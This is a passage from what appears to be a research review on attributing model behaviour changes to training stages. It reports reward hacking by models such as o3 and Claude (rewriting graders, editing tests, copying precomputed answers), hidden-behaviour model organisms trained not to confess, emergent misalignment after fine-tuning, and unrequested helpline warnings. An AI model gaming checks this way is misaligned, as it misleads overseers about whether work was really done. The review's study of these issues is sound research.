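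The agents were generally better at identifying the behavior than the trigger, though the team warns that this may reflect the triggers and behaviors it chose. The trigger is often more useful for inferring a cause. For example, many changes in training could explain why a June version praises users more than its predecessor, but if it does so only when users say they wrote the text themselves, that suggests what kind of examples or ratings to suspect.

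Comparing two models also worked better than examining one. The team planted subtle changes in a model, such as indenting Python code by two spaces instead of four, and tested two nearly identical agents. One had access to both the original and the altered model, and the other had access to only the altered model. The agent with access to both almost always scored higher. Without the original, an agent cannot tell which of a model's many habits are new.

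The team also ran the agents on pairs of released Gemini models. Their findings included:

- When refusing requests about weapons or severe violence, Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helpline information that nobody had asked for. Gemini 3 Pro offered it only when the user mentioned self-harm.
- Asked for a story about a brave member of some profession, Gemini 3 Flash wrote only male heroes and often named them Elias Thorne. Gemini 2.5 Flash varied both the names and the sex of its heroes.
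- Gemini 2.5 Flash read a line break in Python code as a space and so missed an indentation error that Gemini 3 Flash caught.

Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, picked these as some of the most interesting of nearly 50 findings for each pair, and the team spot-checked the results. They are therefore good candidates rather than measured rates. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, the research paper behind Anthropic's tool, likewise presents model diffing as a first step before rigorous validation. An outsider could write new story requests, send them to both Flash models and apply the paired statistics used in matched-prompt comparisons.

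### How side effects hide the intended change

Google DeepMind's agents also failed to find the gender assumption in the Gemma model. They reported that the original wrote long, structured answers while the fine-tuned version wrote short, plain ones, and that the original more often identified itself as an AI in safety-critical conversations. The differences the team spot-checked seemed real. The team attributed the failure to the model organism, which had changed in many ways besides the intended one.

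Fine-tuning examples can teach a model more than the behavior the developer has in mind. If the examples are short and unformatted, the model can learn to write short, unformatted answers to everything. Kempf and colleagues' hypothesis that the Gemma organism gave shorter answers applied to 83% of pairs, while the gender assumption could matter for only a few. A search that looks for common differences will find the difference in length first. The agents' instructions may make this worse because each run ends once the agent has confirmed one difference, so all 50 runs could end on the same conspicuous side effect. Returning to the pairs that known differences don't explain, as VibeCheck does, would help, and so would telling the agent to ignore length and formatting.

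*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau et al., 2026) describes a pipeline that searches for side effects, tests each hypothesis on held-out prompts and limits the expected share of false discoveries. In a test on a Llama model altered to "unlearn" Harry Potter, the pipeline confirmed none of its 135 hypotheses on prompts about personality and values. It confirmed an average of 10 out of 50 on prompts asking the model to complete factual text about people and other subjects, which the altered model more often left incomplete or got wrong. An auditor who had used only the personality and values prompts would have found no side effects.

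Results on model organisms can also depend on how the models were trained, which makes them weaker tests of a search method. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 model organisms, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, and trained them not to confess. An agent that could only chat with one model at a time identified the behavior in 35.5% of runs, and the best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. Most of the gain came on models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it, and it largely disappeared on models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing.

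Some model organisms don't reliably show the behavior they are supposed to have. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), only 7 of 13 AuditBench models showed their documented behavior in more than half of their answers to prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than an unmodified model. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven methods to train small models to have harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines in military contexts. Even when the quirks were about equally strong, the training method greatly affected how easily tools that inspect a model's internals could find them. A success rate measured on model organisms therefore can't be applied to a pair of commercial versions, whose differences come from much larger and more varied training.

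### From a difference to a hypothesis about a training stage

Neither Kempf and colleagues nor Google DeepMind identifies what caused any of the differences between the Gemini models. Access to the weights would not necessarily reveal the causes either. Anthropic found a feature that controls pro-government censorship in two Chinese open models, but says its method does not determine where such features come from.

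Occasionally the content of a difference is a clue to its cause. Pope and colleagues studied a Llama model after researchers had used software to rewrite ten facts in its weights, and found that its answers on unrelated subjects drifted toward Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union. One of the edited facts concerned Tirana, Albania's capital. Jiang and colleagues noticed that many math answers in the supervised fine-tuning data of Tulu 3, an open model, included "I hope it is correct". They then confirmed that Tulu 3 had learned to write the phrase, sometimes even in answers about code, whereas Meta's fine-tuned version of the same base model never did. In both cases the researchers could look at the edits or the data, but an outsider studying Gemini has only the answers, and tables are too common to point to a particular source.

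The rise in tables from 0.7% to 13.9% could still lead to a hypothesis about a stage, for example that Google gave the preview new supervised fine-tuning examples with more tables in them. At least three other causes would fit the same numbers:

| Possible cause | Why it is plausible | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| New example responses | Models imitate the layout of their examples | Whether tables cluster in certain kinds of request |
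| New preference training | Raters or a reward model may favor structured answers | Whether tables appear even where they don't help |
| Training on a larger model's answers | A model can copy its teacher's style | Whether a larger Gemini uses tables for the same prompts |
| A hidden instruction | A system prompt can change style without training | Whether the preview's token counts are higher by a constant amount |

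Each of the three rival explanations has some support as a general mechanism. In VibeCheck, axes of style and tone predicted people's preferred answer with 61% accuracy, so a reward based on human choices could favor a particular style, though 61% is not far above chance. Pope and colleagues found that a Llama model rejected harmful ideas more consistently after training on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. They suggest that it may have picked this up from DeepSeek-R1, which had been trained on human feedback. If so, the Llama model acquired the trait by imitation, but the original cause was DeepSeek-R1's preference training. Hidden instructions can also change a model's answers. When Jiang and colleagues added one line to Gemini 2.5 Flash's system prompt telling it that it was being evaluated, the share of its coding answers that included formal, academic definitions rose by 18 points.

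Some checks in the table separate the causes better than others. A constant difference in token counts would be good evidence of added hidden text. The researcher could then test whether asking for plain paragraphs removes the gap between the versions. Matching a larger Gemini's use of tables would be weaker evidence, because Google may have trained both models on the same examples or ratings. Tables in answers that don't need them would be consistent with either preference training or carelessly chosen example responses.

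The increase in LaTeX could have come from outcome-based reinforcement learning on math problems, but that would not obviously put tables into travel advice. A researcher could sort the prompts by subject to check whether LaTeX and tables increased together. If LaTeX rose only in math answers while tables rose everywhere, the preview may reflect two separate training changes. Finding out whether example responses or preferences produced the tables would require training models that differ in only one of them.

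## The same trait change at several developers

An outsider can't train two Gemini models that differ only in the example responses they were trained on. But several companies build similar models, and they don't all change their training at the same time. If a trait increases in each company's models soon after the company adopts a particular kind of training, the pattern provides evidence about the cause that no single pair of versions could.

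Researchers have tried this kind of reasoning most often on reward hacking, in which a model games the scoring of a task instead of doing the task. For example, a model might edit the test its code is supposed to pass. Some researchers call this specification gaming.

### The argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Several developers adopted a similar kind of training.
2. The same trait then rose in their models.
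3. The developers had little else in common that could have raised it.
4. So the training probably caused the rise.

Each additional developer whose models show the same change helps to rule out causes specific to one company. One company's raters or system prompt can't explain a rise at four companies. The argument is much weaker against causes that reached all four at about the same time.

The suspected cause of reward hacking is outcome-based reinforcement learning. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) dates the method's general adoption to the release of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, and describes the open models of late 2024 as the last generation before it became standard. OpenAI had started using it earlier, with o1.

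### Developers that adopted the training and developers that waited

A stronger version of the argument compares developers that have adopted the training with those that have not yet done so. Newer web text or better hardware would affect both groups, so the change in the second group shows roughly how much the trait would have risen without the training. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

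In an invented example, four developers each release one model in January and another in July. A and B adopt outcome-based reinforcement learning in between, while C and D don't. A researcher gives all eight models the same tasks and counts the runs with reward hacking:

| Developer | Adopted the training | January | July | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 4% | 16% | +12 |
| B | Yes | 6% | 16% | +10 |
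| C | No | 3% | 7% | +4 |
| D | No | 5% | 9% | +4 |

effect = average change at adopters − average change at the others = 11 − 4 = 7 points

The simple argument would have credited the training with all 11 points.

The subtraction gives the right answer only if A and B would also have risen by 4 points without the new training. Nobody can observe that, but the researcher can check whether the two groups changed by similar amounts in earlier releases. If A and B had already been gaining 5 points more per release than C and D, the new training could account for only 2 of the 7 points.

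Suppose C then adopts the training too, and goes from 7% to 15% with its next model while D goes from 9% to 11%. C has gained 6 points more than D. Coincidence could explain one jump at A and B, but it is a worse explanation when the jump recurs at C just after its training changes.

The method's weakness is the small number of developers. If the training made no difference, A and B would still have the two largest rises one time in six, because there are six ways to pick two developers out of four. Sending more prompts makes each percentage more precise but doesn't change those odds. With three adopters among six developers, the odds would fall to one in 20.

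This comparison is mostly no longer possible on leading models, because few large developers still train without outcome-based reinforcement learning and providers are retiring the models from before the change. Most of the evidence comes instead from comparing models that had more of this training with models that had less.

### METR's observations in 2025

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) drew wide attention to the behavior. METR had run o3 on two sets of tasks, RE-Bench, which covers AI research engineering, and HCAST, a larger collection that includes software work. METR found reward hacking on these tasks:

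| Task | Set | Runs with reward hacking | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimize LLM Foundry | RE-Bench | 21 of 21 | Storing the answer in advance so that the program seems fast |
| Scaffolding for Rust Codecontest | RE-Bench | 12 of 28 | Replacing the grader with one that always gives full marks |
| Optimize a Kernel | RE-Bench | 6 of 24 | Overwriting the grader's timer |
| Number List Steganography | HCAST | 6 of 18 | Hiding data in an extra attribute of a list |
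| File Recovery | HCAST | 2 of 6 | Ignoring the C template and writing in Python |

o3 reward hacked in 39 of 128 runs (about 30%) across all of RE-Bench and in 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%) across HCAST. Possible reasons, according to METR, include that o3 could read the entire scoring function on RE-Bench and that those tasks were harder. Since one model's rate can vary more than fortyfold between two sets of tasks, rates that different researchers measured on different tasks can't be used to compare developers.

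o3 often seemed to know that it was cheating. After it had produced one such plan, METR asked ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. Instructions made little difference on the LLM Foundry task. o3 planned to reward hack in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 80% when told not to cheat, and 95% when told to use only methods the designer probably intended. With 20 runs per prompt, these differences could easily be chance.

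METR had noticed similar behavior in o1 and in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It wrote that it had not measured the frequency across models, but its impression was that o3 reward hacked substantially more than earlier models. Together, METR's two detection methods also found five cases in an older model, the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These observations show that the trait occurred in models from two developers, but not that it became more common at both.

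*Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* gives a rough idea of the order. It tested dated snapshots in four scenarios, most of them adapted from METR and from Palisade, another group that tests AI systems. o3 reward hacked by far the most, followed by o1-preview. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reward hacked more than both the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newer Claude Opus 4, so the trait seems to have risen and then fallen at Anthropic within a few months. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's own good result calls for some caution because it was also the judge.

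### Models with more and less reinforcement learning

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models from four developers on the same multi-step tasks, such as searching server logs or repairing a data pipeline. Every task can be solved honestly, but the workspace also contains shortcuts. In one run, o3 found a file of precomputed answers meant for the grader and copied them, which took two tool calls instead of about eight. A program flags runs that use shortcuts, based on their logs. Thaman found three false alarms among 50 flagged runs checked by hand, and no missed cases among 50 unflagged runs.

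At each developer, the model that Thaman considers more oriented toward reinforcement learning reward hacked more often:

| Developer | Less reinforcement learning | More reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, 0.9% | o3, 11.8% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.0% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 3.9% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.8% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 4.6% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3, 0.6% | DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 13.9% |

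If each pair were a coin toss, all four results would go in the expected direction by luck one time in 16, and three of the pairs are poor tests. GPT-4o and o3 differ in many ways, which was also a problem in Transluce's study of false claims about running code. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed more of the tasks than Flash did (83% against 76%), so it may be better at finding ways to complete them, including shortcuts. In the Anthropic pair, the order of release is reversed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the older model, and Thaman places Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the other column based on a judgment that nobody outside Anthropic can check, that reinforcement learning was only one part of a broader training process.

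The DeepSeek pair is a much better comparison because both models have the same architecture and pretraining, so new web text can't explain the gap. After pretraining, DeepSeek trained V3 mainly by supervised fine-tuning, but applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model to make R1-Zero. Thaman calls the comparison strong evidence of an association, whereas *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of such evaluations, calls it suggestive. The weaker description seems fairer when the question is about training stages, because R1-Zero had reinforcement learning but also missed the example responses that V3 learned from. Part of the gap could come from good habits that V3 learned in supervised fine-tuning.

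V3's small rates also look more precise than the sample allows. Thaman reports between 0.4% and 0.8% for each of the four task families, but describes only 60 single-step evaluations per family, plus 35 longer chains in all. One case in 60 would be 1.7%. The rates may be weighted in some way, and it is safer to read them as "close to zero". This uncertainty is too small to explain the 13-point gap.

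*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compares four pairs of open models, from DeepSeek, Mistral, Qwen and OLMo, before and after reasoning-focused reinforcement learning. It uses eight settings, several of which don't involve code. In one, a customer service bot has to send every customer a link for rating it, and it can game its score by leaving the link out for angry customers. In another, an agent has to summarize several articles, one of which is missing, and it can make up a summary that passes the format check.

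Reward hacking rose in all four pairs, by 32% to 170% of its earlier rate. These pairs are the closest real equivalent to the invented table, although every developer is an adopter. The OLMo pair also included preference training between the two measurements, so that rise can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone.

The average increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% elsewhere. This fits the suspected cause, since these developers had trained their models on math and coding problems. But the missing-article task counts as a coding setting, and Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that the earlier models struggled to make any progress on it. A model that can't complete a task can't cheat on it convincingly, so greater ability probably explains some of the coding increase.

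The size of the effect is still very uncertain. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found a 56% increase from DeepSeek-V3 to R1, while Thaman found a rate for R1-Zero 23 times that of V3. The two studies used different tasks, and DeepSeek gave R1 fine-tuning that R1-Zero did not get.

### Whether the developers share the training and the trait

The term "reinforcement learning" doesn't specify what the developer rewards. On Thaman's tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 succeeded about equally often (88.5% and 87.9%), but Opus 4.5 never reward hacked and o3 did so 11.8% of the time. If both developers used reinforcement learning, it isn't enough to produce the trait. Anthropic may have used rewards that were harder to game, or later training may have suppressed the habit. Thaman prefers the second explanation, partly because even Opus 4.5 reward hacked occasionally (1.2%) on harder versions of the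 tasks. That increase is too small to be significant for Opus 4.5 alone, but none of the 13 models' rates fell on the harder versions.

The difference between the two companies also depends heavily on the tasks. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (Rogero, 2026), cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of attempts on an early version of a coding test called MirrorCode. Someone who had seen only Thaman's results would have concluded that Anthropic had avoided reward hacking.

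The choice of prompt can also determine whether two models look alike. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered coding tests to contradict the written instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. On one set of these tasks, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time with a loosely worded prompt. With a strict prompt that told them to stop and report flawed tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell to 1%, while o3's fell only to 33%.

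The same study gives a reason to doubt that every developer's models have the same trait. When GPT-5 and o3 cheated on a harder set of tasks, they used a variety of methods, such as redefining "equals" so that every comparison came out true. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder, an open coding model, edited the tests in more than 79% of cases. A single reward hacking score would hide this difference, which may come from different mistakes in the developers' training.

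METR is unusually well placed to compare developers because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave it access to internal models in early 2026. But its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that METR tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and that any company could have withdrawn without the public finding out. Published results from voluntary programs like this one may not be a fair sample of developers.

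### Training on other developers' outputs

A model can learn reward hacking by imitation. If developer B fine-tunes a model on answers from developer A's model, B's model may pick up that model's shortcuts even if B never rewarded them.

OLMo 3 is a documented case of one developer training on others' outputs. Before reinforcement learning, its developer fine-tuned it on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen's QwQ-32B, both already trained with reinforcement learning. OLMo 3 showed the smallest rise of the four pairs. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues were not surprised, because the "before" model was already partly a reasoning model. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that imitation alone can raise the rate of reward hacking. Three Qwen models reward hacked more after supervised fine-tuning on model-written data, and more still after reinforcement learning.

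Copying between developers can distort the comparison over time in either direction. Suppose C and D in the invented table had trained on A's outputs, and this caused 3 of the 4 points by which they rose. Without the copying, they would have risen by 1 point, and the estimated effect of reinforcement learning would be 10 points instead of 7. If B had copied A, B's rise would not independently confirm that effect. The trait would have originated in A's reinforcement learning but reached B's model through supervised fine-tuning.

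Outsiders know about OLMo 3 because its training data are public. For closed models, they can check dates, since B can't have copied a model that A had not yet released to anyone. They can also look for shared peculiarities. In ImpossibleBench, Anthropic's and OpenAI's models cheated in different ways, which counts slightly against Anthropic's models having learned to cheat from OpenAI's. Claude and Qwen3-Coder both prefer to edit tests, but this is poor evidence of copying because editing a failing test is the obvious way to cheat. An unusual trick shared by two companies' models would be much stronger evidence.

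A shared data supplier would be harder to detect. If two developers bought the same training tasks with the same loophole, both their models could learn to exploit it. The cause would be the faulty tasks, and another developer could use reinforcement learning on sound tasks without this problem. Finding the same odd exploit in both companies' models might suggest a shared supplier, but confirming it would require purchase records or the tasks themselves.

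### Web text, ability, tools and benchmarks

Newer pretraining text contains more writing by AI models and more stories about AI models that cheat. To test whether this text causes the cheating, an outsider can compare models with the same base, as in the DeepSeek pair, or look at recent models that had less reinforcement learning. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in the same month as o3, rarely cheated in ImpossibleBench. That is hard to explain if recent web text was the main cause, though the two models' pretraining may have differed.

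Greater ability is a more serious rival explanation, because a better model will find more loopholes. We can test it by comparing models that perform equally well. On Thaman's tasks, DeepSeek-R1-Zero and an older Claude 3.5 Sonnet both succeeded about 82% of the time, but their reward hacking rates were 13.9% and 0.6%. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, also found no link between ability and attempted cheating in its cybersecurity tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates of attempted cheating from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The other studies that Rogero reviews have mixed results. Two found that more capable models generally cheat more, with an exception for one developer in each, and a third found the opposite.

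Matching models on ability is also hard because successful cheating raises ability scores. When cheating counted as failure, METR (2026) estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person about 11 hours. When cheating counted as success, the estimate rose to more than 270 hours. Researchers should therefore match models on tasks with the loopholes closed.

Tool access is easier to control. Thaman gave every model the same shell, Python interpreter and file access, so GPT-4o had the same opportunities as o3. The models could still differ in how much they had practised with tools, and a model that has learned to explore folders will come across the grader's files more often. This matters less in tasks without tools. In one of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' eight settings, the model only answers a multiple-choice question after learning which wrong answer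 will score highest. Averaged across the pairs, reward hacking rose after reinforcement learning in seven of the eight settings, so practice with tools is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Common benchmarks could matter in two ways. First, the tests that researchers use may have loopholes that strongly affect the measured rate of reward hacking. When Thaman closed the loopholes, the average rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8% while success hardly changed. But loopholes can't explain a difference between two models that face the same ones. Second, developers may all train toward the same public coding tests and so teach their models the same bad habits. Newly written tasks that look nothing like those tests would show whether the habits also appear elsewhere. The larger increase in coding settings doesn't distinguish training toward coding benchmarks from rewarding working code, because both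 would produce it.

Even a convincing pattern across developers does little to explain one particular release. In AISI's tests, the cheating rate was 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With 475 runs for GPT-5.4 and similar numbers for the others, these differences could be due to chance. If they were real, knowing that reinforcement learning tends to increase reward hacking would still not explain why the rate fell and then rose at a company that used it throughout. The explanation would depend on how OpenAI had changed its rewards, tasks and safety training between versions.

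## Experiments on open models and through fine-tuning services

Outsiders can't retrain the June version without its new preference training to see whether it still flatters users. They can run similar experiments on open models, some of which come with training data and intermediate checkpoints. Some developers also sell fine-tuning services, which let customers train a closed model further on their own examples. Either experiment can show that a type of training produces a trait, but the researcher still has to argue that the same type of training produced it in the June version.

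### Comparing checkpoints between stages

The Allen Institute for AI publishes a checkpoint after each training stage of its OLMo 3 and Tulu 3 models, so anyone can measure a trait before and after each stage. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) used these checkpoints to investigate the tendency of most chatbots to give the same one-word answers. When 105 models were asked to name a tree in one word, 95% of their answers were "oak", and when they could pick any word, 46% were "serendipity".

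Parikh put 96 such prompts to each checkpoint, 20 times each, and scored how surprising its answers were given those of the 105 models. Apart from a small correction for answers that no other model gave, the score is:

surprisal = −log₂(share of the other models' answers that match)

An answer that matches half of the others scores 1 bit, and one that matches a quarter scores 2 bits. A lower average means a more conventional model.

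| Model | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 5.88 | 2.44 | 2.18 | 2.15 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.82 | 3.74 | 3.36 | 3.26 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 8.69 | 5.62 | 5.75 | 5.92 |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) brought the largest drop in all three models. But these numbers exaggerate its role, because a base model often fails to answer the question, and SFT partly teaches it to answer. Parikh therefore compared the probabilities that each base model gave to about six popular answers per category. The base models ranked the most popular answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, against 17% by chance, and SFT did not raise that share. Much of the preference apparently came from pretraining, and SFT made it visible in the answers.

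The effect of a training stage can also depend on what came before it, even within one model family. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) measures how often OLMo 3 models write "wait", a word that reasoning models often use when they reconsider a step. Reinforcement learning multiplied the rate by about 2.5 when it started directly from the base model, but raised it by only about 15% when it started from a checkpoint that had already been through supervised fine-tuning and preference training.

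Researchers can make this comparison because OLMo 3 has several published branches that start from the same base. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) uses 13 OLMo 3 checkpoints, six of which were trained with reinforcement learning without prior supervised fine-tuning or preference training. The developer of a closed model normally releases only the final model from one branch.

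Published checkpoints show the effects of one training recipe. To test whether different data would have had a different effect, researchers have to run the training stages themselves, as Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) did in *Value Drifts*. They fine-tuned four base models, two from Meta's Llama 3 family and two from Qwen3, on either the WildChat conversations or Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers. During training, they asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and collected five answers to each. GPT-4o classified the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92%.

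The choice of examples had a large effect. Training on WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's neutral share on immigration by 38 points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca instead raised its neutral share by only 1 point and its supportive share by 15. The datasets differ in the same way. In the samples that Bhatia and colleagues examined, 72% of the WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive. Neither dataset's creators had set out to teach a model opinions about immigration.

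The team then applied preference training with two widely used datasets and three methods. They describe the resulting changes in values as minimal, which fits most of their figures, but one method, SimPO, raised the supportive share on climate change by 27 points.

Bhatia and colleagues suspected that the effects were usually small because the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets differ more in style than in values. To test this, they created a pair of answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and the other opposing it. When the supportive answers were preferred, DPO made the smaller Llama model much more supportive on immigration. Training on the same pairs with PPO, a reinforcement learning method that penalizes the model for moving too far from its starting point, left the model's support unchanged. The effect of preference training on values therefore depended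 on both the answer pairs and the training method, and outsiders usually know neither for a closed model.

### Crossing base models with fine-tuning data

A crossed design trains each base model on each fine-tuning dataset, which separates the effects of the two. If a trait varies with the dataset, fine-tuning is the likelier source. If it varies with the base model, the cause probably lies in pretraining.

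*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) applied this design to 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgment like those psychologists find in people. For example, a model shows anchoring if it recommends a larger allocation of money after the prompt has asked whether it intends to allocate more than 74%. The score is the difference between the model's answers to the biasing prompt and to a neutral one, scaled to run from −1 to 1.

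The team chose two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, because their usual fine-tuned versions had opposite scores on some biases. One of these was belief bias, in which the believability of a conclusion affects whether the model accepts the argument for it. The table gives the scores for valid arguments:

| | Fine-tuned on Tulu-2 | Fine-tuned on Flan |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B base | −0.32 (original pairing) | Mostly negative |
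| T5-11B base | Mostly positive | +0.50 (original pairing) |

When the datasets were swapped, the models usually kept the direction of bias associated with their base model, as we would expect if the bias came from pretraining.

Itzhak and colleagues trained each of the four combinations three times with different random seeds, because the order of the examples and the starting values of the new parameters can also change a bias score. They then grouped the models by base and by dataset, and measured how well each grouping separated them with a silhouette score, where 1 means the groups are cleanly separated and 0 means they overlap. Across the 32 biases, grouping by base scored 0.104 and grouping by dataset scored 0.028, against 0.014 for random groups. This supports the claim that the base influences these biases more than the fine-tuning data does. It gives less support to the claim that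 pretraining determines them, because even grouping by base separated the models only loosely.

One objection is that the team fine-tuned with LoRA, which may change a model too little to overcome what it learned in pretraining. However, they found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other people had fully fine-tuned on two datasets. A second objection, which is harder to answer, is that OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as pretraining text, so a bias that stays with the base model does not necessarily come from the text.

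Bhatia and colleagues also crossed bases with datasets but got the opposite result. Llama and Qwen models both became more neutral on immigration after training on WildChat and more supportive after training on Alpaca, so the change in this trait depended on the dataset. A researcher therefore can't assume that the answer for one trait applies to another. Flattery would need its own crossed experiment, and only the developer could run it with the March and June bases.

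### Tracing "delve" to preference training

Chatbots are known for overusing certain words, and a popular explanation is that human raters liked those words. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) first searched 26.7 million biomedical abstracts for words that had become more common between 2020 and 2024 for no obvious reason. They kept the 21 that ChatGPT-3.5 also used more than human authors did. One was "delves", which had risen from 0.21 to 14.38 uses per million words.

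They then looked for the source of the words, which were much rarer in Wikipedia, news text and older scientific abstracts than in ChatGPT's writing. This counts against pretraining text as the explanation. The words were also not especially common in any national variety of English, which counts against a theory that they came from the dialects of the workers who provided feedback.

To test the role of later training, Juzek and Ward gave human-written and ChatGPT-written abstracts to Llama 2's base and chat versions and measured each model's uncertainty about the next word. The chat version's uncertainty fell from 1.051 on the human abstracts to 0.886 on ChatGPT's, while the base version's barely changed. Something after pretraining had therefore made text like ChatGPT's more predictable to Llama. But the chat version had been through both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, and the two sets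 of abstracts differed in more than the 21 words being studied.

They also asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without the words. The 607 usable ratings showed no significant preference overall. When "delve" appeared in the first sentence, people preferred the version without the words, possibly because they already associated "delve" with AI.

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tried again with a larger experiment. They had the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue 9,853 abstracts. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 uses per million words in the base version to 51.4 in the Instruct version, and "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. They also recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, to compare pairs of abstracts where one had more of the words that the Instruct version favored. In the 4,039 ratings left after exclusions,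 people chose the abstract with more of these words 52.4% of the time.

This is still an indirect test of preference training, partly because the Instruct version also had supervised fine-tuning. Juzek and Ward argue that supervised fine-tuning is not known to cause overuse of words, but the OLMo 3.1 32B checkpoints provide a counterexample. The base version never answered "serendipity" in 199 attempts at picking a word. The model gave that answer 14% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, 7% after preference training with DPO, and 2% after reinforcement learning.

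The raters' preference may also be weaker than it looks. The main statistical test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although each person rated up to 20 pairs. A second analysis accounts for this, and its published figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points (0.524/33.2). The 52.4% result is then only about 1.5 standard errors above 50%, which is not statistically significant by the usual standard. The paper reports a very small p-value for this analysis, but it appears to come from comparing 52.4% with 0% instead of 50%.

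The experiment could not test "delve" because Juzek and Ward removed every abstract that contained one of the 21 original words. When one of the abstracts contained "nuanced", the word whose use had risen most, people chose the version with more of the favored words only 46.6% of the time. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stood out and put people off.

Neither study trained a model on the ratings to see whether its vocabulary changed. A more direct test would train two copies of an open checkpoint that had only had SFT, one on ordinary preference data and the other on the same data balanced so that these words appeared equally often in the preferred and rejected responses. If only the first copy began to overuse the words, preference training would be the cause in that model.

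*Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) extends the explanation to another habit, attributing chatbots' frequent use of "not X, but Y" sentences mainly to RLHF. It acknowledges that it extrapolates from research on words and did not compare a base model with its later versions.

### Training a closed model through a fine-tuning service

A customer of a fine-tuning service uploads example conversations, and the provider trains a private copy of its model on them. The customer can prompt that copy but never receives its weights. This lets an outsider experiment on the closed model itself instead of an open substitute.

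A fine-tuning service adds training after the developer's stages, and the customer can't remove or replace those stages. A researcher could train the March version on replies full of compliments and measure how much more it flattered people. They still could not obtain the missing version, which is the June model with March's preference training.

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2025 on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The resulting model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites later work that produced the same effect in open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families by fine-tuning them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations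 for extreme sports.

An experiment like this needs a control, because any fine-tuning could disturb a model's earlier training. OpenAI researchers included one when they reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and used GPT-4o to write a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one to each question. They fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers, with three random seeds, and tested them on 44 unrelated prompts.

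The copies trained on wrong answers became broadly misaligned, and those trained on correct answers did not. One copy trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Both groups were trained on the same questions, so neither the subject of the questions nor fine-tuning in general can explain the difference. Subtly wrong answers produced slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

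To check whether GPT-4o's safety training mattered, Wang and colleagues also repeated the experiment on a version that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Before it was trained on wrong answers, that version scored 7% on their misalignment measure, mostly because of a few narrow problems. The training made it about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version. These rates can't be compared directly with those from the original experiment, because the OpenAI team used a stricter grader.

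### Possible causes and actual causes

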